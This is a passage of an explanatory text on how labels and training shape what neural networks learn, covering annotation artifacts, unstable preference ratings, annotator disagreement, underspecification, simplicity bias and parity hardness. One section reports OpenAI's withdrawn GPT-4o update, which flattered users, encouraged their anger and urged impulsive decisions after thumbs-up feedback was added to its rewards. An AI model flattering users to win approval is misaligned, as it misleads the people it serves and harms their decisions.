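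The instructions given to crowd workers can also leave patterns in a data set that reveal the labels. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To build a large data set for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a picture caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspected that the workers' habits gave away the answers, so in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* they trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone, without the captions. If those sentences held no clues to the labels, the classifier would have been right about a third of the time. It was right 67% of the time, and about 53% of the time on a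 newer data set, MultiNLI.

The workers had taken natural shortcuts. To write a false sentence, they often used a negative word such as "nobody". To write a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write one that might be true, they added a detail that the caption did not mention, such as a purpose or a feeling. Each worker followed the instructions and most of the labels were right, so relabelling would not have exposed the problem.

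The researchers then divided the test examples into those that the half-input classifier got right (the easy part) and those that it got wrong (the hard part). One of the best networks of the time scored 86.5% on the whole test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. This suggests that the full networks also relied on the writers' habits. But if the pattern in Guo's image study also holds for text, the hard part may contain more label errors, which could account for some of the drop.

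A half-input test can also miss a cue that depends on both sentences. If the second sentence tends to repeat words from the first when the answer is "implies", a classifier that sees only one sentence cannot detect this. So although a high score proves that there is a problem, a low score does not rule one out.

### What preference labels reward

Developers of language models often want replies that are helpful, honest and safe, but these qualities are hard to label directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score replies instead. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The intended concept is a good reply, but the label records a person's reaction to one reply on one occasion.

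People's ratings of model replies can be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined repeated ratings in PRISM, a data set of conversations with language models, and reports 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical message and reply differed by at least 15 points. For example, one person scored the same reply to "Hello", a short greeting with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, the content gave people no reason to have a stable preference. In another 14, people could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way. A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model, for instance, might seem balanced or evasive.

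This classification depends on how the researchers interpreted the content. The greeting's contradictory scores may have another explanation, because people in PRISM score replies from several models side by side. The same plain greeting could deserve a high score next to a bad reply and a low score next to a better one. A reward model given only the greeting would still receive contradictory labels.

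Even a stable preference may depend on something irrelevant. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, built several data sets of paired replies from the same prompts. A reward model or a fixed rule chose the preferred reply in each pair, so the labels did not come directly from people. For 200 pairs from each set, a language model named the three most prominent differences between the replies. Huang and Goyal counted a difference as desired if it concerned a relevant quality, such as truthfulness, and favoured the preferred reply. Only 36% to 43% of the differences met this standard.

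Many of the other differences concerned style or tone. Even among the differences in relevant qualities, only about 58% to 67% favoured the preferred reply. These figures depend on another model's judgement and on a list of qualities the researchers chose, so they only roughly indicate how much of the training signal is useful.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five public preference data sets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model gave a higher score to the reply labelled as preferred in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth contained only programming tasks, and the model disagreed with its labels less often, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to see. The reward model had also learned from preference data, so when it disagrees with a label, either could be wrong.

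In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) try to discover what the labels reward, whereas the audits above start with a list of qualities or a score. Their method represents each reply as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other for each pair of replies. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each difference down into a few features from a larger set. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. The method then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a reply's chance of being preferred.

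An audit of a data set can reveal two limits. The replies in each pair may never differ in some quality, in which case the labels contain no information about whether people want it. The labels may also reward the opposite of what the developers want. Across seven data sets, a few features accounted for most of what an ordinary reward model could predict. Reddit users preferred jokes and informal language, while annotators in two other data sets disliked them. Visitors to LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous models, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic replies.

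These votes may accurately record what the visitors wanted, but a developer who treats them as a measure of good behaviour would still be mistaken. The developer can notice this much more easily from a readable description than from thousands of separate votes. The descriptions show only correlations, however, so annotators may have been responding to something else that often accompanied the feature.

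Descriptions also leave something out. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements, such as accepting a paper, awarding a prize or voting for a joke, that people had made for their own reasons. For each of 42 tasks, they compared a model trained directly on the texts with one that used only programs and written criteria. The programs and criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The researchers tried to remove irrelevant cues and to allow for criteria they had not found, but they do not claim that the rest is all tacit knowledge. If part of it is, developers who replace human judgements with a written list of criteria will lose something people care about.

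### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had become excessively flattering. It also validated people's doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It published a short explanation the next day and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

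According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and the company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

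The thumbs-up was a proxy label. A person may sincerely approve of a flattering reply at the time, even if it leads them to a bad decision a week later. More feedback of the same kind would have measured momentary approval more accurately, but not whether the advice was good.

OpenAI's tests had a similar weakness. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but a trial that measures whether users like a model tends to favour flattery for the same reason that the buttons do. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision.

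This account traces a failure from the label to the model's behaviour in use, but outsiders cannot check it as they can check the health-care study. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the button signal, so the size of that signal's contribution remains unknown. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make flattery worse in some cases.

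### When annotators disagree

Developers usually combine several people's labels by taking a majority vote or an average. This works well when everyone is trying to report the same fact and makes independent mistakes, but if people follow different rules, the combined labels can reflect a rule that none of them used.

Suppose three annotators for the forum consider coarse jokes, sly mockery and harsh criticism. The first would remove jokes and mockery, the second mockery and criticism, and the third jokes and criticism. Each type gets two votes out of three, so the majority would remove all of them, although every annotator would have kept one. Gârbacea (2026) similarly argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training a language model on pooled preferences fits it to an average user who may not exist. If users split 60–40 between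 those who like direct answers and those who like caveats, the model suits only the majority.

Developers need to know why labels differ before deciding how to combine them. Some disagreement is error. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) analysed people who had labelled small pictures of ten kinds of familiar things, such as cats and trucks. Nine of them passed the data set's attention checks, yet their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The correct label doesn't depend on how tired the labeller is, so it makes sense to correct these labels or give them less weight.

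Label errors are harder to identify on questions of value. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a language model from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to disable a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the researchers removed the annotators who contradicted themselves most, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average, so the effects of inconsistency did not cancel out across annotators.

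The audit shows that the pooled answer depends heavily on which annotators are included, but it does not establish which answer is better. Someone who gives every request close to 100 will look very consistent, whether or not they read it carefully, so selecting consistent annotators may favour people who consider almost everything harmful. The researchers also could not identify unreliable annotators in advance, since demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

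Annotators can also each label consistently while understanding the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Clearer instructions might remove this disagreement. Developers can test this by asking annotators to explain their answers, agreeing on a definition and having them label the same examples again.

If people still disagree once they understand the question, know the relevant facts and have had time to reflect, there may be no single intended concept. The snake in the ImageNet photograph belonged to one species, whatever the annotators thought. Whether a toy gun counts as a gun depends on what the classifier is for, so its developers can decide. Whether a forum should remove mockery of a religion may depend on values that its members do not share, and using more annotators would only measure their disagreement more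 precisely.

The triangle inequality shows what this means for a network. Suppose that two groups of members want rules that differ on 10% of comments. For any single filter,

d(group A, filter) + d(filter, group B) ≥ d(group A, group B) = 0.10.

Even with better labels and longer training, the two groups' failure rates must add up to at least 10%, so the filter must fail at least one group on 5% or more of comments.

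Gârbacea proposes giving people models that adapt to their own preferences within shared safety limits. This suits questions such as how much detail an explanation should contain, because one person's choice need not affect anyone else. It suits a forum less well, because members could each filter what they read, but the forum would still need one decision about whether to delete a comment for everyone. Someone has to choose whose rule to follow, and that choice becomes part of the intended concept.

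### From faulty data to a faulty network

An audit of a data set can find a fault but cannot show whether a network trained on the data will learn it. A shortcut may predict the labels even if a particular network never uses it. For example, a convolutional network could not have used position to tell the stars from the moons. The half-input classifier proved that the writers' habits predicted the answers, but networks trained on the same sentences could have differed in how much they relied on those habits.

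Wrong labels also differ in how much they affect training. If annotators mislabel a random 12% of pictures, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over many classes, the correct class remains the most common label for each kind of picture, so a network that learns the most common label will still be right. If the same number of errors falls on a few recognisable kinds of picture, such as sidewinders labelled as horned vipers, the network can learn the error as a rule.

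A further difficulty with ImageNet is that the recent audit covers only the validation images, which researchers use to score networks, not to train them. When Volkov and colleagues scored models against the corrected labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for networks trained conventionally on labelled images, but by 5% to 6% for multimodal language models, which handle both images and text. One possible explanation is that the conventional networks had learned ImageNet's labelling habits from its training images, so errors in the original validation labels lowered their scores less. But the two groups also differ in size, training data and how they give answers, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

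Tests of a finished network have the opposite limitation. Winkler and colleagues showed that ink changed a network's output, but not what in the training data had caused this. To connect a fault in the data to a fault in the network, researchers need to train networks with and without the data fault and compare them, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they changed the label from cost to illness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing annotators who rate harm inconsistently would produce a better reward model.

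## Theory: which rule training picks when several fit the data

Many rules usually fit the same examples, and training returns only one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues distinguish two ways training can return the wrong one.

Sometimes the wrong rule scores best on the data. For example, a doctor who marks a mole with surgical ink may know something that the photograph does not show, so a rule that uses the ink can predict the diagnosis better than any rule that uses only the skin. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because the ink would predict the diagnosis in those too.

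The other failure is underspecification, in which many wrong rules score as well as the right one. Let R(f) be the average loss of rule f on new inputs of the same kind as the training data, and let ε be a difference too small to matter. The nearly equal rules that training could return then form the set

F* = {f : R(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε}.

If F* contains both the intended concept and a shortcut, more than one rule achieves the best learnable score, so something other than the score determines which rule the network follows.

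After a structural failure, developers have to change the data or accept a lower score on it. With underspecification, they can in principle get the right rule without losing held-out accuracy, if they find another way to select it. Training the same network several times can help tell the two failures apart. If the wrong rule scores best, every copy should have much the same defect, whereas copies from an underspecified problem may fail in different ways.

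### An epidemic forecast from early cases

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of an epidemic that has only two unknown numbers. Let S be the share of the population that can still catch the disease and I the share that is infectious. The number β is the daily rate at which an infectious person infects others while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The infectious share then changes at the rate

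dI/dt = βSI − I/D.

The first term is new infections and the second is recoveries. Early in the epidemic S is close to 1, so the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only this difference.

Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 a day. People might stay infectious for one day, with β = 1.1, or for 20 days, with β = 0.15, since 1.1 − 1 and 0.15 − 0.05 both equal 0.1. At the start, each infectious person infects R = βD others, which is 1.1 for the short illness and 3 for the long one. In this model the infectious share peaks at

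1 − (1 + ln R)/R,

or about 0.4% for the short illness and 30% for the long one. In a city of a million people, the same early counts are compatible with a peak of about 4,000 infectious people or about 300,000.

D'Amour and colleagues generated artificial case counts from the model and fitted β and D to the early counts by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts both values slightly to improve the fit. Two fits that matched the early counts equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting started.

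The model was correct, because it had produced the data. More precise counts of early cases would improve the estimate of the growth rate but would still not give separate values for β and D. Epidemiologists estimate the two separately using evidence other than case counts, such as how the virus develops in patients and how often people meet.

### Fifty networks that differed only in their random seed

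A neural network has millions of parameters, so its F* is harder to write out. D'Amour and colleagues instead sampled from it by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters. They then tested the copies on ImageNet's validation images, distorted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

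| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| The same, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| The same, with altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| The same, with motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| The same, with altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

On ordinary images the copies had almost the same accuracy. On pixelated images the spread in accuracy was more than 20 times as large, and a copy's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict how well it handled the distortions. Despite their similar accuracy, two copies gave different answers, on average, on 16% of the validation images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. The same procedure and data had therefore produced many different learned concepts.

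A larger classifier, pretrained on about 300 million other images, was more accurate and more consistent. But two copies of it disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet, even though they started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the last stage of training.

The seed also affected which shortcuts a language model used. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, five times from scratch, and then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 copies did about equally well, with scores between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each copy rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for other professions and measured how strongly the ratings correlated with the real share of women in each one. The correlation was about 0.3 in some copies and 0.7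 in others, and it was only weakly related to how well a copy did the task. Some copies had therefore learned to rely heavily on a gender cue that they did not need to be accurate.

The table of image results also shows a limit of comparing copies trained with different seeds. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, while a change of seed typically moved it by two or three. Most of the failure was common to all 50 copies, so comparing them cannot explain it. Perhaps the best rule for ordinary images is a poor one for pixelated images. Or there may be many equally good rules, and this architecture and training method nearly always pick the same kind. For example, the network that sorted stars from moons might have used position with every seed.

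Disagreement between copies is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but agreement does little to rule it out. D'Amour and colleagues describe their test as conservative. A preference that all the copies share must come from the data or the training method's inductive bias.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

Networks tend to learn simple rules rather than complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) turns this tendency into a numerical prediction by comparing learning with data compression.

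Suppose one person wants to send another the labels of N examples, and both already have the inputs. The sender can first describe a rule and then send whatever the receiver still needs to recover the labels exactly. If the rule gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for that label. A label with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a label with probability 0.99 costs about 0.0145 bits. The expected length of the whole message is

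model bits + N × (unavoidable bits + excess bits).

The model bits are the length of the rule's description. The unavoidable bits come from randomness in the labels that no rule could predict. The excess bits measure how much worse the rule's probabilities are than the true ones. Since the unavoidable bits are the same for every rule, the shortest message uses the rule with the smallest value of

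model bits + N × excess bits per example.

Marty and colleagues propose that neural networks choose rules roughly as this formula predicts.

Consider three hypothetical rules the comment filter could learn. The first flags comments that contain swear words, and the second flags comments whose meaning is abusive. The third uses every available cue, including signs of which part of the forum a comment came from, because annotators labelled some parts more strictly than others. This third rule predicts the training labels best but would fail in a new part of the forum.

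| Number of examples, N | Swear words: 500 + 0.30N | Meaning: 2,500 + 0.20N | Every cue: 12,500 + 0.15N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,500 bits | 4,500 bits | 14,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 30,500 bits | 22,500 bits | 27,500 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 300,500 bits | 202,500 bits | 162,500 bits |

A more complicated rule gives a shorter total description once it saves more bits on the examples than it adds to the model. The rule based on meaning needs 2,000 more model bits than the swear-word rule and saves 0.10 bits per example, so it overtakes the swear-word rule at 2,000/0.10 = 20,000 examples. The rule that uses every cue needs another 10,000 bits and saves another 0.05 bits per example, so it overtakes the rule based on meaning at 10,000/0.05 = 200,000 examples. The rule based on meaning, which is the robust one, therefore gives the shortest total description only between 20,000 and 200,000 examples.

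More data can therefore help or harm. Below 20,000 examples, the filter learns a shortcut because it has too little data to justify a better rule. Above 200,000, more data won't fix the failure, because the rule that uses every cue predicts the labels best. There may be no amount of data at which training picks the robust rule. If the rule that uses every cue needed only 3,000 model bits, it would beat the swear-word rule from about 16,700 examples, before the robust rule could.

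The formula also describes underspecification. If two rules have the same excess bits, an ideal compressor would choose the one with fewer model bits, however many examples of the same kind the developers collect. But it would make the same choice each time, so the formula does not explain why copies trained with different seeds disagree.

Marty and colleagues tested their account on small networks that classified handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. In one version of the task, the digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time, which made it an easy but imperfect cue. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and networks trained on more relied on the digit's shape.

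In another version, the researchers reversed the meaning of the colours in half the images, so colour alone was useless. A pattern in the last column of pixels, which they call a watermark, indicated which meaning applied. A network had to memorise 100 of these patterns to use the watermark. The researchers also switched 15% of the labels, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 85% of the time, whereas colour and watermark together predicted every label. Networks relied on shape when they had an intermediate amount of data and on the watermark when they had more.

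To predict when a network would switch rules, the researchers estimated each rule's model bits by training networks on data in which only one cue was informative and adding up the extra loss before a network mastered it. They found the actual switch by shuffling one cue at a time across the test images and measuring how much accuracy fell. Across different noise levels and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

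By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples, so using the measure to explain why networks with few examples learn simple rules is somewhat circular. The prediction is still informative, because the researchers measured each cue separately and then predicted which one the network would use when the cues competed. However, they had to know the competing cues in advance, and developers often do not. The networks were also small, and they moved from one cue to another gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

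### Why gradient descent can learn a shortcut first

Training changes the parameters a little at a time, rather than comparing complete rules by their total bits. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that these small steps can lead to a shortcut even when the network could learn a rule that scores better on the data.

Each input in their problem is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. These exceptions are the minority group, and the rest are the majority. The other numbers are random noise. Copying the third number gives the right answer with probability 1 − λ, while the XOR rule is always right.

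The network has one layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input numbers and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then combines these outputs, using another weight for each neuron. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the network by taking a fresh batch of examples at each step and moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch.

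All the weights start small. The third number agrees with the label on average, so each training step pushes the neurons to respond to it. After a brief initial adjustment, each neuron's weight on this number grows roughly exponentially.

The weights for the XOR rule can also grow exponentially, but the initial push towards XOR is weaker than the push towards the shortcut by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic terms. With d = 10,000 input numbers, it is about 100 times weaker. This is because neither of the first two numbers predicts the label on its own, and a neuron can detect their combination only on examples where these two numbers determine whether its sum is above zero. Usually the many noise numbers determine that.

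The shortcut then slows down the learning of XOR. An example's influence on a training step is proportional to

1/(1 + e^γ),

where γ, the margin, is positive if the network classifies the example correctly and grows with the network's confidence. The influence is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and less than 0.01 when it is 5. Once the shortcut classifies the majority confidently, those examples have almost no influence, so they no longer help the network to learn XOR. Minority examples keep nearly all their influence, because the network gets them confidently wrong, but there are too few of them to change the outcome.

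LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This remains true after about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. Training can find the XOR rule when there is no shortcut, unlike some rules that a network can represent but training cannot find.

The proof that XOR stays suppressed assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, so the minority group's share of the data falls to zero as the inputs get longer. In real data sets, that share is usually fixed. The analysis of the early steps does not need the assumption about λ.

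With a fixed minority share λ, the gradient from the few badly misclassified examples eventually balances the gradient from the many well-classified ones. This happens when the margin reaches γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 2.2 if the minority is 10% of the data. The shortcut then stops growing, and the network has a chance to learn XOR. In simulations with a large enough minority group, several neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and with larger groups the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It still kept the shortcut, with some neurons following XOR and others following the third number.

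For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time at which XOR overtakes the shortcut:

time = ln(√γ* / w) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*),

where w is the initial strength of the XOR feature and time means the number of steps multiplied by the size of each step. With w = 0.01, the formula gives about 13 for a minority of 10%, 59 for 1% and 404 for 0.1%. Rare counterexamples delay the right rule in this calculation but do not prevent it, although a developer may stop training before the crossing. The evidence is preliminary, since the formula leaves out interactions between neurons and nobody has proved the result for a whole network.

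The description-length account leads to a similar conclusion. Copying the third number requires about 0.47 excess bits per example with a 10% minority, but only 0.011 with a 0.1% minority. If the difference in model bits stays the same, the switch to XOR needs about 41 times as much data with the smaller minority. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula, the crossing takes about 32 times as long. Both accounts suggest that adding a modest number of counterexamples can matter more than adding many ordinary examples.

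### How the optimiser changes the preference

The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which rule a network learns. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare SGD with Muon, a faster optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. SGD makes the largest changes in the directions where the gradient is largest. Muon rescales each update to a table of weights so that the update is about the same size in every independent direction.

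The effect is easiest to calculate in a two-layer network without nonlinear steps. Let s be the strength of a pattern that links inputs to outputs in the data, and let σ be the strength with which the network has learned it so far. Under gradient descent,

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ),

and the time needed to learn the pattern is proportional to 1/s. Under a simplified version of Muon, σ grows as t² until it reaches s, so the time is proportional to √s. A pattern of strength 4 takes a quarter as long to learn as a pattern of strength 1 under gradient descent, but twice as long under simplified Muon. Gradient descent learns strong patterns first and weak ones later. Muon learns them all at the same pace, so it lacks this form of simplicity bias.

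To see how this affects shortcuts, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits and let its position reveal the digit. The network trained with SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape, while the network trained with Muon relied mainly on the pixel, so SGD did better on digits without the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon did better on those digits, because SGD prefers the strongest pattern and that was now the pixel instead of the shape.

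SGD favoured the shape of a handwritten digit over a single pixel when the pixel was faint, though a person would probably call the pixel simpler. Simplicity depends on the training method and on how strongly each cue appears in the data. The comparison also used each network's best accuracy at any point in training, measured on digits without the pixel. A developer who did not know about the pixel could not have known to stop training then.

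Another experiment tested whether networks discover a shared structure. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to continue sequences that moved around a circle of eight numbers. The training sequences moved forward by 1, 2 or 3 places or back by 1 or 3. The network trained with SGD could also continue sequences that moved back by 2, but the network trained with Muon could not. The Muon network had apparently learned the steps more separately.

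SGD lost this advantage with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, and also with the addition of layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, both common parts of transformers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about large language models trained with Muon. SGD also can't readily replace Muon in these models, because training at that scale with SGD is often unstable.

### Is the preference for simple rules a fault?

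Without some preference among rules, a network could not generalise. Suppose an input consists of seven yes-or-no answers, so there are 128 possible inputs, and the developers have labels for 64 of them. There are 2⁶⁴ rules that match the labels, and for any unlabelled input, exactly half of these rules output "yes". A method that picked one of them at random would do no better on new inputs than tossing a coin.

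Complicated rules would also dominate such a random choice, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the length of their descriptions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argue that networks are biased towards simple rules strongly enough to offset this growth exactly. They studied rules with yes-or-no inputs and estimated how likely a network was to express each rule before training. They combined this estimate with how well each rule fitted the data, and accurately predicted what networks learned with SGD. On their account, networks generalise because they are biased towards simple rules and the data also have a simple structure.

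This explains why networks often succeed on new inputs of the same kind, but it does not show that the simplest rule is the intended one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that on hard problems it probably isn't. Engineers worked for decades on tasks such as recognising objects, so a very simple rule that appears to solve one is more likely to exploit a quirk of the data than to be a solution everyone overlooked. This is a judgement about likelihood, since some tasks do have simple rules, and it applies best to tasks with a long record of failed simple solutions.

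Simplicity bias can even lower accuracy on ordinary held-out data. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that depend on fine texture, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. The networks relied mostly on gradual changes across the image, such as shading, although finer details predicted the answer better. When the researchers removed the most gradual changes from the training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial distortions, such as fog.

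Removing part of an image cannot add information about its class. The original images already contained the finer details, so a better rule was available and training did not find it. The gains are the largest the researchers observed, and they removed the amount that worked best for each task. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of everyday objects and animals, removing the gradual changes raised accuracy by only 0.6%.

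The preference for simpler rules helps when the intended rule is simpler for the network than the other rules that fit the data, and does harm when a shortcut is simpler. Starting from a different network may change the result.

Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general data set, can change which rule training picks. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to specify some rules, because the network has already learned part of what they require. In the comment-filter example, suppose that pretraining on ordinary text cut the rule based on meaning from 2,500 bits to 700. That rule would then overtake the swear-word rule at 2,000 examples instead of 20,000. But pretraining might also teach the network to recognise different communities by their writing. If this cut the rule that uses every cue from 12,500 bits to 2,700, that rule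 would take over at 40,000 examples instead of 200,000.

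## Theory: rules a network can represent but not learn

A network can represent some rules that it cannot learn through training, however many examples the developers collect. Comparing rules by their length in bits ignores this limit, because it assumes that the network can learn each rule given enough examples.

This is optimization error, one of the three errors that Maier and colleagues distinguish. A larger or different network may reduce approximation error, and more examples may reduce estimation error, but neither necessarily helps when training fails to find the right parameters.

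A perfect data set removes only the estimation error. If developers had every possible input with its correct label, the intended rule would have the best score, but the small steps of training might still not reach parameters that produce it.

A family of rules called parities isolates this kind of error. Each parity depends on a hidden subset of the input's bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. Very little data can be enough to identify the subset. An input whose only 1 is in position 7 has the label 1 exactly when bit 7 is in the subset, so for 30-bit inputs, 30 such examples are enough, one for each position. A modest network can also represent any parity, so if training on plentiful data still fails, the cause is neither a lack of data nor the size of the network.

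### Measuring sensitivity

Parity is difficult partly because flipping any one of the chosen bits always changes the output. Theorists measure this kind of dependence with sensitivity, which is defined for Boolean functions, rules that turn a string of bits into a single bit. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of the same length.

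Three bits give eight possible inputs. The table compares the parity of all three bits with the majority rule, which outputs whichever value is more common.

| Inputs | Parity | Flips that change parity | Majority | Flips that change the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

On three-bit inputs, parity has an average sensitivity of 3. For majority, the average is (0 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 0)/8 = 1.5. A rule that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at any input length. The differences grow with length. For 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101 and majority only about 8, because its average grows roughly as the square root of the length.

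### Why gradients reveal so little about a parity

Partial progress on parity also does not improve accuracy. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that has found nine of the ten chosen bits is no more accurate than one that guesses.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, show what this means for training. The labels affect the gradient only through their correlation with the effect of changing each parameter. For a network with given parameters, that effect is a fixed function of the input. A fixed function cannot correlate strongly with many rules that are uncorrelated with one another, because the squares of its correlations add up to no more than its own mean square. With d bits there are 2^d parities, so the average squared correlation is tiny. The resulting bound is

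Var ≤ G²/2^d,

where Var is the average squared distance between the gradient for a randomly chosen parity and the mean gradient over all parities, and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters.

For 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than G/33,000. Developers estimate the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a random error of roughly G/√B. They would need batches of about a billion examples to make that error as small as the part that depends on the target.

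The bound holds for any architecture, so a larger network would not help. In the experiments, networks with one hidden layer had more than enough units to represent every parity, but at around 30 bits their accuracy was still no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

This is strong evidence, but not proof, that stochastic gradient descent must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual inputs. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) suggests that carefully chosen initial parameters might even make gradient descent reconstruct it.

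### A hard class can contain easy rules

The bound applies to a parity picked at random from a large class. If developers knew which bits mattered, they could set the parameters by hand or choose an architecture that suits the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits.

Calling a class of rules hard therefore means that no single efficient method of the given kind learns every rule in it. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that the class of all rules neural networks can express is hard for gradient descent because it includes every parity. The class would be hard even if gradient descent learned most of its rules easily. The theorem does not show whether the rule a developer wants is one of the hard ones.

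Furman and colleagues also investigate what makes a rule hard to learn. They study tree tensor networks, which arrange small tables of numbers in a tree, with each table combining the outputs of the branches below it. These networks can express every parity, so the class of rules they express is hard to learn for the same reason.

A local minimum is a parameter setting where every small change makes the loss worse, and training can get trapped there even if a better setting exists elsewhere. Furman and colleagues prove that if the network can express the target, every local minimum is also the best possible setting, as long as no smaller parameters would produce the same outputs. Under these conditions, training cannot fail by getting trapped in a local minimum.

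The difficulty may instead come from saddle points, where the loss is flat but still falls in some direction. For the parity of n bits, the researchers identify a saddle point near which a move of length r lowers the loss by at most

C r^(n/2 + 1),

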